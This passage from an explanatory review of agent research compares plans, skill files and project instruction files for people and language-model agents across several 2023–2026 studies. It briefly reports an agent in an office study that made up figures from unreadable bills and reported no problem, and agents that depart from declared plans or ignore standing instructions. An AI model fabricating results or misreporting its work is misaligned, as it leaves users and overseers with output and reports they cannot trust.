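The first plan works with totals. The free throws gave 60 points and the two-point shots gave 150, which leaves 135 of the 345 points. That is 45 three-point shots, or three per game. The second plan starts by dividing 345 by 15, which gives 23 points per game. Subtracting 4 for free throws and 10 for two-point shots leaves 9 points, or three shots. Most people preferred the first plan, but only 30% of those who used it answered correctly, while everyone who used the second did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that people chose totals because the method was more familiar.

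The paper gives only people's results for these two questions. The agent might have had the same problem with the single search, since a bad search result can mislead a person or an agent. The difference between the basketball plans could be smaller for the agent, because small numbers help a person who does some of the arithmetic mentally, but an agent that uses a calculator can multiply 10 by 15 as easily as 10 by 1.

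### Correct steps, badly carried out

A correct plan can still fail if the person or agent following it carries out a step badly. Among 100 failed attempts at the least helpful plans, this happened in most of the attempts by people and most of those by the agent. For instance, one step required multiplying the number of letters in "Jessica" by the price per bracelet. The user counted six letters instead of seven and got 12 instead of 14.

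Other failures came from wrong or ambiguous steps in the plan itself. One plan for finding the average number of branches per foot in several trees divided the average number of branches by the average height, which gives a different number. But the researchers had checked the plans by hand before the experiment, so probably few wrong steps remained. In a company where nobody checks the plans, wrong steps could cause a much larger share of the failures.

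The finding also does not show that people and the agent made the same mistakes. A person who miscounts letters and an agent that searches for the wrong phrase both carry out a correct step badly, but the person might need a reminder to check the count, while the agent might need an example of a good search.

How closely newer agents follow their plans still matters. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that software holding agents to the structure of their plans raised their success rate on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, from 48% to 92%.

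### How much of the disagreement is noise

Agreement of 60% could mean that different plans suit people and the agent, or that the experiment often failed to identify the better plan. Suppose the same plan is always better for both, and the experiment identifies it with probability *r* for each of them. The two results agree if both are right or both are wrong:

**agreement = r² + (1 − r)²**

If *r* is 0.72, this gives 60%. The observed figure could therefore arise even if exactly the same plans suited people and the agent.

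An *r* of about 0.72 is realistic. Suppose people succeed 70% of the time with one plan and 60% with the other, and eight people try each. The better plan scores higher 57% of the time and ties 19% of the time. If a coin toss settles the ties, *r* is 0.66 and the expected agreement is only 55%. The real experiment also measured time, which adds some information, and plans that differ more are easier to tell apart. But the agent's results are less certain because three runs can produce only four success rates: none, one-third, two-thirds or all. Many pairs of plans probably tied on accuracy, so the agent's speed decided which ranked higher.

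Researchers could estimate the noise by dividing the people at random into two groups and counting how often both groups do better with the same plan. This would give a rough upper limit on the agreement anyone could expect. If the two groups agreed on only 60% of pairs, the agent would be as good a guide to what helps people as other people are. Balepur and colleagues do not report such a figure. Five runs of their statistical procedure agreed perfectly on the better plans, but all five used the same data. The better plan in each pair also led to clearly better results than the worse one, but they had sorted the plans by those same results, which would produce a gap even between two identical plans.

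Noise is a poor explanation for the reward models' results, because random errors pull agreement towards 50% and not below it.

*The Default Trap* (2026) proposes a design that accounts for noise. Researchers write two plans that differ in one detail, such as whether an agent looking for a hotel should check ratings or prices first. They run each plan twice and also run the agent without a plan. The repeated runs show how much the agent's behaviour varies under the same plan, and the run without a plan shows what it would have done anyway.

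The results might also be different with a current model. GPT-4o is more than two years old, and a model that reasons before it answers could probably solve most of these questions without any plan. The two plans would then differ mainly in how long they took. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models, and a useful one would need harder tasks.

Longer tasks might reveal larger differences between people and models. A plan with three steps, shown one at a time, takes up little of a person's working memory or a model's context window. Neither has to decide whether to write a program, and an early mistake can affect only a few later steps. The noise probably makes people and the agent look less alike than they are on these questions, but the short tasks may make them look more alike than they would over a day's work.

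### Pipelines designed for crowds

Language models wrote all the plans in Planorama, but an older experiment started with plans that people had designed for human workers in *crowdsourcing*, where a company or researcher gives small tasks to many workers online. The workers may be careless or have little time, so researchers developed *pipelines* that divide a large job into small pieces and combine the results. For example, the Find-Fix-Verify pipeline shortens a text in three steps: some workers mark passages that are too long, others rewrite them, and a third group votes on the new versions.

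In *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* (2023), Wu, Zhu and colleagues had students at Carnegie Mellon University rebuild seven such pipelines with text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. Each student compared a rebuilt pipeline against a single prompt for the whole task, using at least three test cases of their own. Other students graded whether the rebuilt pipeline followed the original.

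| Pipeline | Task | Rebuilt | Followed the original | Better than one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map-Reduce | Write an essay in parts, then merge them | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| HumorTool | Write satire in up to eight small steps | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Iterative Process | Think of ideas, each worker building on the last | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Microtasking | Sort items in many small steps | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Find-Fix-Verify | Shorten a text | 3 | 2 | 1 |
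| Price-Divide-Solve | Divide an essay until each part is easy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Task Paraphrase | Label the roles in a sentence through simple questions | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sixteen of the 19 pipelines followed the original, but only 10 did better than a single prompt. The sample is small, and the students judged their own results, so the table can't show which kind of pipeline suits models best. The students' descriptions of what went wrong are more useful.

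The basic division into parts usually worked, but the model had trouble with things people did without instructions. Human workers who merge paragraphs leave out what does not fit, but in one essay about a university, the model kept two conflicting answers and said the mascot was both a Scot and an owl. HumorTool's original workers also chose which of the eight small steps to use. Most students had the model do all eight, and the result contained too much material. Only one student selected four steps and combined them into a working sequence.

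A step with several requirements could also be too large. When one student asked the model to find many kinds of writing problems at once, it focused on spelling and missed the wordy passages, even though the student wanted to shorten the text.

Some human weaknesses were easier to correct in the model. For example, crowd workers who see earlier ideas tend to produce similar ones. The model did this too, but simply asking it for something different changed its answers. Wu and colleagues doubt such an instruction would work on people.

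Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, also rebuilt three crowd pipelines and concluded that models need more explicit help to produce varied work. The two findings are compatible because a crowd's answers vary when different people write them, whereas a designer has to ask a single model for variety.

Two of the three students who rebuilt Find-Fix-Verify dropped the vote on the new versions. One explained that models lack the variation and errors of human workers. This was a mistake, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the Tower of Hanoi experiment later relied on votes between such answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues add that models have limited ability to check their own work, so a designer cannot simply ask the model whether its answer is good instead of holding a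 vote.

The original pipelines also relied on their user interfaces. In Find-Fix-Verify, workers selected a passage with the mouse, so it always matched the text exactly. The model had to quote the passage instead and often changed the wording, so the student's program could not put the shortened version back in the right place. The student solved this by instructing the model to quote only passages that appeared in the text. A short program that searches the text for the passage would be more reliable than this instruction.

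## What happens when an agent is told which steps to follow

Planorama showed its agent one step at a time, but developers usually write the whole procedure into the agent's instructions at the start, and nothing forces the agent to follow it. Such a procedure can put steps in order, as in "Read the claim, check the receipts, then approve it", and it can supply facts that the agent could not work out for itself, as in "Claims over £200 need a second signature". The 2026 experiments suggest that facts usually help a strong model more than order does, although a list of steps alone was more useful than one might expect.

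### A plan for fixing bugs

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied how closely programming agents follow the plan in their instructions. They used SWE-agent, the harness with the 100-line file viewer described earlier. Its standard instructions divide the repair of a software fault into four phases:

1. **Navigate:** find and read the relevant code.
2. **Reproduce:** write a new test that fails because of the fault.
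3. **Patch:** change the code.
4. **Validate:** run the test again and write further tests to check the change.

Most programmers know this routine, and it contains no facts about any particular fault, so it is a good way to find out what effect the order of steps has by itself.

The agent worked on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems that people have reported in open-source software. It ran on four models, none of them among the strongest of 2026: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a small model specialised in programming. Each model attempted every problem with eight versions of the plan, for a total of 16,000 runs. One version was the standard plan and another had no plan at all. Two versions left out a phase, two added something, one changed the order, and one repeated the standard plan every five steps.

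### Measuring whether an agent followed the plan

Software sorted each agent's actions into phases. Liu and colleagues then calculated three scores:

**phase score = phases of the plan that the agent carried out / phases in the plan**

**order score = the most phases whose first appearances follow the planned order / phases in the plan**

**fidelity score = phases in the plan / (phases in the plan + kinds of phase the agent added)**

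Overall compliance is the geometric mean of the three scores, the cube root of their product. Suppose an agent finds the faulty code, changes it and stops. It has carried out two of the four phases, so its phase score is 0.5. The two phases are in the right order, but the order score also divides by four, so it is 0.5 as well. The agent added nothing, so its fidelity is 1. The product is 0.25, so overall compliance is its cube root, 0.63.

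| What the agent does | Phases | Order | Fidelity | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Navigate, patch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Reproduce, navigate, patch, validate | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| All four phases, then the project's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

An agent loses more points for skipping a phase than for swapping two, because skipping lowers two of the scores. It also loses points for running the project's existing tests, even though Liu and colleagues consider this good practice. The scores don't measure quality, so an agent that writes a useless test gets full credit for the reproduction phase.

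### Following the plan and solving the problem

With the standard plan, the agents that solved a problem had followed the plan about as closely as those that failed.

| Model | Problems solved | Compliance when solved | Compliance when not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

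The difference was statistically significant only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 mini followed the plan slightly less closely when it succeeded, because it often skipped the reproduction phase on easy problems, where the bug report probably made clear where the fault was. It also followed the plan less closely than DeepSeek-V3 but solved many more problems, so a company that judged the two agents by how closely they followed the plan would have preferred the worse one.

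Comparing plans is more informative, because the researchers, not the agent, chose the plan. The next table shows how each change to the standard plan affected the number of problems solved.

| Change to the plan | GPT-5 mini | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | Slightly worse | Slightly worse | Much worse |
| No reproduction phase | Clearly worse | Clearly worse | Worse |
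| No validation phase | Much worse | Less affected than by the loss of reproduction | Slightly worse |
| Existing tests at the start and end | Little change | Little change | Worse |
| Written summary at the end | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Reproduction after the patch | Somewhat worse | Somewhat worse | Little change |
| Reminder every five steps | Better | Better | Better |

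This table omits DeepSeek-R1 because many of its failures had little to do with fixing bugs. Under several of the altered plans, it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format until the harness ended the run. This happened 349 times without the reproduction phase and 413 times with the added summary. A change to a plan that seems harmless to a person can evidently disrupt a model's output in ways unrelated to the plan's content.

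Without a plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still went through most of the standard phases, presumably because they had learned the routine in training. The two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from reading the code to changing it, and their performance fell the most, so the plan had helped them even though they followed it only loosely.

Plans with a missing phase were worse overall than no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced the fault more consistently with no plan than with one that left out only the reproduction phase. They apparently treated the incomplete list as complete. This matters for anyone who writes down only the unusual steps and expects the agent to fill in the obvious ones.

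The full plan also caused some failures. Each model solved some problems only without a plan, from 11 for DeepSeek-R1 to 34 for GPT-5 mini. Most of these differences were due to chance, but between 4 and 16 problems per model remained after the researchers set aside those with unstable results. In these runs, they found that the plan had led the model to write a faulty test and then keep changing its patch to satisfy it. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model may have remembered some of these solutions from its training data.

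### Why extra early steps got in the way

DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer problems when the plan added running the project's existing tests before making any change. This is the most surprising result, because running the tests first is a sensible way to find out what already works. Liu and colleagues conclude that extra phases help only when they fit the strategy a model has already learned, and that early phases can distract a model that does not use them naturally.

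Some of the evidence fits this explanation. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already ran existing tests without being told to, and the new plan hardly affected them. DeepSeek-V3 did not already run them, and it did worse with the new plan. The summary made little difference to any of the three models, since it comes at the end and cannot interfere with the repair.

The data do not establish the cause, though. DeepSeek-R1's runs broke down over tool calls, so the evidence that an early phase does harm comes from only one model and one added activity. That plan also added tests at both the start and the end, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the early and late tests. Existing tests produce long output, and the researchers report that DeepSeek-V3 turned to setting up the test environment and to irrelevant results. Long, distracting text early in the context window could cause the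 same trouble whatever the model's strategy. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small are also the stronger models here, and they might simply cope better with an extra task.

The plan with a different order partly tests this explanation. DeepSeek-V3 tends to skip reproduction when not told which steps to follow, so moving this phase after the patch should suit it better. The number of problems it solved rose from 191 to 196, but its success rate on the problems with stable results did not improve, going from 38.3% to 38%. To test the explanation properly, researchers could place the same extra phase early in one plan and late in another, and shorten its output in half of the runs.

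Small differences in results between plans mean little, because outcomes vary even when the plan stays the same. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and found that 401 problems had the same outcome every time for GPT-5 mini, but only 287 did for DeepSeek-R1. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the outcomes therefore changed from run to run. The researchers repeated the experiment on problems from SWE-bench Pro, which are harder and less likely to appear in training data. Compliance there was 13% lower on average, and agents often gave up on writing a test that reproduced the fault.

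The finding about reminders is the easiest to apply. The plan comes at the start of a text that soon fills with code and error messages, and repeating it every five steps puts it near the end again. The reminders improved compliance with the plan only in DeepSeek-V3, but all the models solved more problems. They may have worked mainly by bringing the agent back to the repair when it had started to explore unrelated folders. Since the reminders contained no new information, repetition alone can help an agent use information it already has.

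### Skill files written by people

A *skill file* is a document of instructions and resources that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. It usually comes in a folder that may also contain scripts, templates and reference material. The agent first receives only a short description of each skill and opens the full document if the description matches its task. Skill files can therefore contain far more than the four-phase plan, including facts and ready-made programs.

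*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skill files help. Its 87 tasks come from eight fields, including finance, natural science and office work, and most would take a specialist one to four hours. Automatic tests check whether each result is correct. Contributors supplied skill files for each type of task, and reviewers rejected any file that contained the answer to the specific task being tested.

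Across 18 combinations of a model and a harness, agents completed 50.5% of tasks with skill files, compared with 33.9% without them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. In a further test of three combinations, the agent wrote its own skill files before attempting the task.

| Agent | No skill files | Its own skill files | Skill files curated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
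| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The curated files added 18.2 to 24.8 points for these agents, while the agents' own files cost them 8.1 to 11.5 points.

An average skill file would probably help less than the ones Li and colleagues tested. They chose files from the top quarter by quality, which scored an average of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for publicly available skills. They also rejected tasks where skill files made no measurable difference. This selection is reasonable for comparing agents, but it makes the average gain a poor forecast of what a company should expect from a skill it downloads from the Internet.

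### What the good skill files contained

The largest gains came from specialised information. In one task, agents used American government data to find which river stations were at risk of flooding. Without a skill file, they tried simple thresholds or unsuitable statistics and succeeded in 1.9% of runs. The skill file specified the log-Pearson type III distribution, which the responsible agency uses, and showed how to call it in Python. Success rose to 68.5%. In another task, agents analysed the holdings that investment funds report to the American financial regulator. No agent succeeded without help, but with a file that explained where to find the reports and how to read them, agents succeeded in 68.5% of runs.

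Li and colleagues looked for what the ten tasks with the largest gains had in common. The files for these tasks supplied scripts with suitable settings, the right data source and its quirks, the exact format of the result, or a rule that any correct answer must satisfy. Their descriptions were also specific enough for the agent to recognise that the file applied. Most of these features are facts or tools, and few concern the order of the work.

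The results by field show the same pattern. Skill files added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. Models have seen a lot of programming and mathematics in training, so a skill file on either gives them less new information.

The five tasks with the longest files gained 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for tasks with short or medium-length files. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 or 19 for tasks with fewer. But these figures compare different tasks, and a task may have a long file because it is difficult. To show that length itself reduces the gain, the researchers would need to shorten the file for the same task.

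Agents succeeded less often with skill files than without them on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues conclude from the run records that some files led agents to use a needlessly heavy method, displaced a better method the agents had of their own, or required software the agents could not debug. All three are plausible ways for a human procedure to hurt a model's performance. But the largest drop was 7.4 points, a difference of four runs out of 54 (18 combinations with three runs each), so some of the 13 drops may well be due to chance.

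### Why the agents' own skill files failed

The agents that wrote their own skill files did so under unusual conditions. One session of the model read the task and wrote the files, but it was told not to solve the task, so it had to describe a procedure it had not completed. A new session then attempted the task with only these files.

Li and colleagues closely examined a small number of these runs. In ten of twelve, the agent never opened the files, so their content could not have made a difference. In a run with Claude Code, where both sessions shared one trial, writing the skill file used up the time for the task. The session that wrote the file had already produced a correct result but left it in a temporary folder because it was not supposed to solve the task.

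Other files contained mistakes presented as fact. In a task about a scanned object, the agent's own file gave the measurements as millimetres and included a script that converted them. The solver relied on the script and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The curated file included a warning against this assumption. Even this example is less clear than it looks, because the organisers later changed the test to accept the reading in millimetres as well.

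Unopened files can explain why the agents gained nothing, but not why they did worse than with no files. Claude Code did worse partly because it lost time. The cause is less clear for the other two agents, which wrote their files in advance. The experiment shows that this way of producing skill files works badly, but it gives little evidence about whether a model can write a good one.

### Skill files written after a success

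In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents write skill files under better conditions. Their agent, MUSE-Autoskill, first attempted each task without help. If the attempt produced a usable solution, the agent turned the record of its work into a skill file, then repeated the task five times with the file. The researchers used 75 tasks from SkillsBench and ran every agent on GPT-5.5.

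MUSE-Autoskill produced usable skill files for 47 of the 75 tasks, and on those 47 its files did better than the human ones. Across all 75, the human files did better, because tasks without a file from the agent counted as zero. The middle row of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Tasks | No skill files | Its own skill files | Human skill files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 tasks with a file of its own | 74.9% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
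| 28 tasks without one | About 0% | Counted as 0% | About 24% |
| All 75 tasks | 47.0% | 53.4% | 59.7% |

The agent could hardly ever do the remaining 28 tasks alone. It had no successes to learn from, so it could not write files for them. Files written by people raised its score on these tasks from zero to about 24%. An agent can therefore record and improve what it already does, and a person can supply knowledge it has been unable to find.

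Several differences between the two studies favour the agent's own files in MUSE-Autoskill. There, the agent wrote them from a finished solution, while the agents in SkillsBench were told not to produce one. The harness also listed the available skills at the start of each task, so the agent was less likely to overlook them. The agent then faced the same task again, so details from the first attempt still applied. Lin and colleagues checked 50 of these skills and found no stored answers, but some contained file names, folder paths or ranges of numbers from the original run. They acknowledge that testing on the same task may overstate the benefit.

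One skill file lowered an agent's success rate from 80% without help to 20%. The task was to control the temperature in a simulated building, and the file recorded a way of tuning the controller that had suited the random variation in one run. The variation was different in new runs, so the same tuning no longer suited it.

The skill files also helped another agent, Hermes, which scored 59.0% on the 47 tasks without skill files, 64.3% with the human-written ones and 82.8% with those from MUSE-Autoskill. The files therefore do not depend on the harness that produced them. But Hermes also ran on GPT-5.5, so the experiment can't show whether a file written by one model helps a different model. Testing that would give better evidence on whether models write better instructions for models than people do.

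On a second benchmark of 100 cases, MUSE-Autoskill completed 43% without skill files, 48% with skill files it wrote itself and 72% with files written by people. Here too, cases for which it had no file of its own counted as failures.

When an agent can write a skill file, doing so may soon reduce its total token use. Writing one took a median of about 364,000 tokens. The agent then used about 499,000 tokens per task, compared with 579,000 without a file. At 80,000 fewer tokens per task, the agent saves more than it used to write the file by the fifth use. Writing a file therefore makes sense for a monthly report but not for a task that comes up once.

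### Instruction files in software projects

Many software projects now contain a file of standing instructions for agents, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The harness loads it at the start of every session, whatever the task. These files resemble notes for a new colleague. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,300 such files. About two-thirds described the structure of the software, 62.3% gave the commands to build and run it, and only 14.5% mentioned security.

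Voria and colleagues studied whether agents obey these files in real projects. They collected 621 versions of instruction files from 268 projects, and 6,541 code changes made by agents. For each instruction that was explicit and left visible traces, a language model wrote small programs to check whether a change complied. They kept a program only if it passed a set of trial cases and agreed with at least one other program written independently.

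Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they tended to follow each one either consistently or never. Which instructions they followed depended partly on the type of instruction and partly on the agent. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent will follow every rule most of the time, and they need to check the important rules individually or enforce them with software.

This method examines only finished changes, so it can show whether the result has the required features but not whether the agent worked in the required order. It also can't show whether the instruction caused the behavior, since an agent that would have written tests anyway appears to comply with an instruction to write them.

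Gloaguen and colleagues ran a controlled experiment, summarised by Voria and colleagues, to test whether the files help agents solve problems. Files written by developers raised success slightly, while files written by language models lowered it slightly, and costs rose by about 20%. Agents used a tool far more often if the file named it. The pattern resembles the one in SkillsBench. Developers' files may help more because a model mostly summarises code that the agent could read for itself, whereas a developer may know things that are not in the code.

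The evidence on resource use is mixed. In another study that Voria and colleagues cite, Lulla and colleagues associate AGENTS.md files with 28.6% less running time and 16.6% fewer tokens. A file that saves the agent a long search can reduce the resources a task uses, while one full of extra requirements can increase them, so both results could be right for the files and tasks they studied.

### Facts or order

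OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 recommends avoiding step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters", which fits the idea that agents need facts more than steps. The guide is a company's statement about its own product, not independent evidence. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their tests. They advise people who write skill files to concentrate on details that an agent can't infer rather than aim for completeness.

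The strongest support comes from tasks that agents could not do alone. Knowing that a flood analysis consists of collecting data, fitting a distribution and comparing the results does not help an agent that picks the wrong distribution. Human files made the most difference in specialised fields and gave MUSE-Autoskill its only successes on 28 tasks. In the bug-fixing experiment, by contrast, changing the order of the phases had modest effects, partly because Devstral-small ignored the new order and reproduced the fault first.

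The bug-fixing experiment also provides the best evidence against a simple version of this idea. The four-phase plan contained almost nothing the models did not know, yet all four solved fewer problems without it. Repeating the plan also helped. A list of familiar steps can evidently prevent an agent from stopping early or losing track of its task, much as a checklist does for a person. The two models that already followed most of the phases unprompted gained least from the list, so stronger models may need such lists less, though the experiment included only two weaker models, too few to be sure.

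MUSE-Autoskill's own files raised its score from 74.9% to 85.2%, even though they contained only what the same model had already discovered. A new session starts without the discoveries of the last one, so what an agent lacks depends on what is in its context window as well as on its training.

None of these studies tested the facts and the order of steps separately within the same document. Li and colleagues also note that skill files make the context longer, and that they did not compare them with irrelevant text of the same length. A direct test could compare three versions of one skill file. For the flood task, the first would name the data source, the distribution and the output format in random order. The second would list the steps in the right order without naming any of these, and the third would contain both. If the first version worked nearly as well as the third, people who write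 procedures for agents could leave out most of the steps they would write for a new colleague.

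## Letting the model divide the task itself

An agent that needs few of the steps a new colleague would need may do better to divide the task itself. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares divisions made by people with divisions made by models. A division that people fix in advance gives more consistent results, and its designers can build in checks for mistakes that models often make, but it can't adapt to the task. A model can fit its division to each task, but it may skip a necessary step or add irrelevant ones. Many systems therefore combine the two, with people writing an outline and the model filling in the details.

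### Dividing only after a failure

If an executor fails at a step, the step is probably too large for it. Prasad, Koller and colleagues used this idea in *ADaPT* (2023). The executor first attempts the whole task. If it reports a failure, a planner (another call to a model) divides the task into a few subtasks and states whether all of them are necessary or any one is enough. Each subtask then goes through the same procedure, until the executor succeeds or the division reaches a maximum depth. A strong executor may therefore need fewer subtasks than a weak one for the same task. With GPT-3.5, the method raised the success rate by up to 28 percentage points on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks mentioned earlier.

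A short calculation shows when it pays to try first. Suppose an attempt at the whole task costs *a*, dividing the task and doing the parts costs *b*, and the attempt succeeds with probability *q*. Trying first costs *a* every time, plus *b* whenever the attempt fails, or a + (1 − q) × b on average. This is less than *b* if

**a < q × b**

If an attempt at the whole task costs 10 cents and the divided task costs 40, trying first is cheaper on average as long as the executor succeeds more than a quarter of the time.

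The calculation assumes that a failed attempt does no damage and that the executor detects the failure. In the office study, an agent that could not read photographed bills made up the figures and reported no problem. ADaPT would have accepted that spreadsheet, because no reported failure would have triggered a division. The method's reliability therefore depends on how well each attempt is checked.

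### Choosing a method for each type of task

A system can also decide how to divide a task before attempting it. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that uses the task's type and complexity to choose how to divide it, carries out the task that way, and then estimates how far to trust the answer. If confidence is low, the system switches to a more elaborate method.

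The researchers first compared six methods on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to find out which method suits which task. The table gives some of the average scores. In the story task, the model must write a story that includes the answers to five trivia questions.

| Method | School mathematics | Programming | Story with trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 32.8% | 83.6% | 46.5% |
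| Write a chain of thought | 93.5% | 86.2% | 49.6% |
| Plan and solve in a single call | 92.1% | 84.5% | 48.8% |
| Decide on one step at a time, in separate calls | 91.6% | 89.9% | 61.5% |
| Plan everything, then do the subtasks in order | 92.5% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| Plan everything, with independent subtasks side by side | 90.8% | 84.3% | 64.3% |

In school mathematics, the model has to write out its intermediate results. Any method that lets it do so scores above 90%, and more elaborate ways of dividing the task don't improve the score. Separate calls help with the trivia questions because the questions are largely unrelated. In programming, the best method lets the model respond to the result of each step, but it beats chain of thought by less than four percentage points.

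Separate calls also use far more tokens. On the story task, planning everything and then working in order took about ten times as many tokens as the single-call method that used the most. Doing independent subtasks side by side took roughly four times as many. The selection stage is meant to avoid separate calls on tasks that don't need them, and Liu and colleagues report that no fixed method both used fewer tokens and was more accurate than their system.

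The planner and the executor can be different models of different sizes. The researchers combined three sizes of planner with three sizes of executor, all from the Qwen2.5 family, and tested them on competition mathematics. A larger executor raised accuracy much more than a larger planner did. This suggests that a developer who can run only one large model should use it as the executor. The result may not hold outside mathematics, because even a perfect plan for a mathematics problem leaves the executor with all the calculation.

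### Measuring how far the parts depend on each other

A planner can sometimes calculate where to divide a task instead of relying on trial and error or on the type of task. *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called ACONIC, which applies to tasks made up of choices and constraints on those choices.

In their example, Alice has to meet Bob and Charlie separately. Alice and Charlie are free in the morning and the afternoon, but Bob is free only in the afternoon. An assistant that books Charlie for the afternoon leaves no time for Bob. So the assistant has to consider the two meetings together.

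ACONIC represents such dependencies as a network. In the paper, each point is a yes-or-no choice, with a separate one for every person, time and place, but the idea is easier to see with one point per meeting. A line joins two meetings if they share a person, because nobody can attend both at once. Software then sorts the meetings into overlapping groups. Any two joined meetings must appear together in at least one group, and the groups must form a tree in which all the groups containing a given meeting are connected. The best arrangement is the one whose largest group is smallest, and the size of that group minus one is the network's *treewidth*.

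Suppose Charlie also has to meet Dana, who is free all day. Alice's meeting with Charlie shares a person with each of the other two meetings, but those two share nobody. Two groups are enough:

- **Group 1:** Alice with Bob, and Alice with Charlie. Bob can only do the afternoon, so Charlie gets the morning.
- **Group 2:** Alice with Charlie, and Charlie with Dana. Charlie is busy in the morning, so Dana gets the afternoon.

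The partial solutions fit together because they agree on the one meeting that both groups contain. No group has more than two meetings, so the treewidth is 1. If Charlie had to meet Bob instead of Dana, every two meetings would share a person. All three would then have to be in one group, and the treewidth would be 2.

Treewidth can stay low no matter how long a task gets. Twenty meetings in a chain, each sharing one person with the next, have a treewidth of 1, and the assistant never has to consider more than two meetings at once. If all twenty meetings include Alice, the treewidth is 19, and the assistant can't divide them into smaller groups. The two tasks would be equally large if we measured them by counting steps.

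Zhou and colleagues tested the method on SATBench, a set of logic puzzles told as stories. The model assigned values to the choices over several rounds. The two versions of the test differed only in whether the model received all the conditions in every round or just those in the group where something was currently wrong. Giving it only the selected conditions raised the share of puzzles completed from 49.3% to 58.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 21.5% to 36.5% for Llama-3-70B. Whether a model solved a puzzle depended on both the puzzle's treewidth and its number of groups, and the stronger model could handle more of each. In principle, a planner could use the limit of what a particular model can handle to decide how much to give it at once.

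The method also helped with database questions. To answer a question about singers and concerts, a model may need a third table that records who sang where, even though the question doesn't mention it. Models given one connected part of the database at a time reached 56.1% accuracy, compared with 50.7% using *Tree of Thoughts*, which explores several lines of reasoning.

ACONIC has limited practical use because someone must first translate the task into choices and constraints. SATBench comes with that translation, so the experiment skipped what is often the hardest part. Once the translation exists, an ordinary program can solve the puzzle directly, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, and an agent that can run code should call that program. Treewidth is more widely useful than the method, because it explains why some long tasks divide easily and some short ones don't. It isn't specific to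 language models, so a person who can keep three to five items in mind should benefit from small groups too, although the researchers tested only models.

### Recursive calls over long inputs

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a harness for inputs that are too long for the model's context window. The harness keeps the input outside the window, as a variable in a programming environment. The model receives the question and basic information about the input, such as its length. It then writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and passes selected pieces to further calls of a language model. The answers return to the program, and the main model uses them to write its own answer. The researchers report that the method handled inputs up to about 100 times as long as the model's window.

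Suppose a model has to count how many of 5,000 customer letters complain about late delivery. A search for the word "late" would miss a complaint like "I'm still waiting". The model can instead write a program that divides the letters into 100 batches of 50, uses a separate language model call to count the complaints in each batch, and adds up the counts. This is programmatic tool calling with a language model as one of the tools, so the program can catch details that a fixed rule would miss, such as the clerical error in the attendance example.

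Letting the model divide the task works well for the letters because each can be understood alone. But in a long contract, a definition on page 3 may change the meaning of a clause on page 900, and the model will misread that clause if a call includes only page 900. The cost is also hard to predict because the model decides how many calls to make as it works.

### Whether agents carry out the plans they declare

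All these methods assume that the executor does what the plan requires. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tested this assumption on four benchmarks with three models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. For each task, the model first chose one of four *planning modes*:

- **Predefined:** write the whole plan, then follow it without changes.
- **Sequential:** do one step, look at the result, and revise the rest of the plan if necessary.
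- **Hierarchical:** divide the task into subgoals and those into smaller subtasks, which separate workers carry out.
- **Search:** write several competing plans, try each from a fresh start, and keep the best attempt.

In one condition, the model's plan became part of an ordinary agent's instructions, and the agent decided on each action as it went along. In another, software enforced the mode the model had chosen. In the hierarchical mode, for example, the software handed out the subtasks one by one.

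The ordinary agents often departed from their plans. According to the paper, they carried out the declared steps in order in 22% to 45% of runs on three of the benchmarks, although its results table gives 12% for Gemma on SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software faults. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, the share was 42% to 68%. They followed longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, another set of web tasks, DeepSeek kept to 73% of its shortest plans but 6% of those with more than ten steps.

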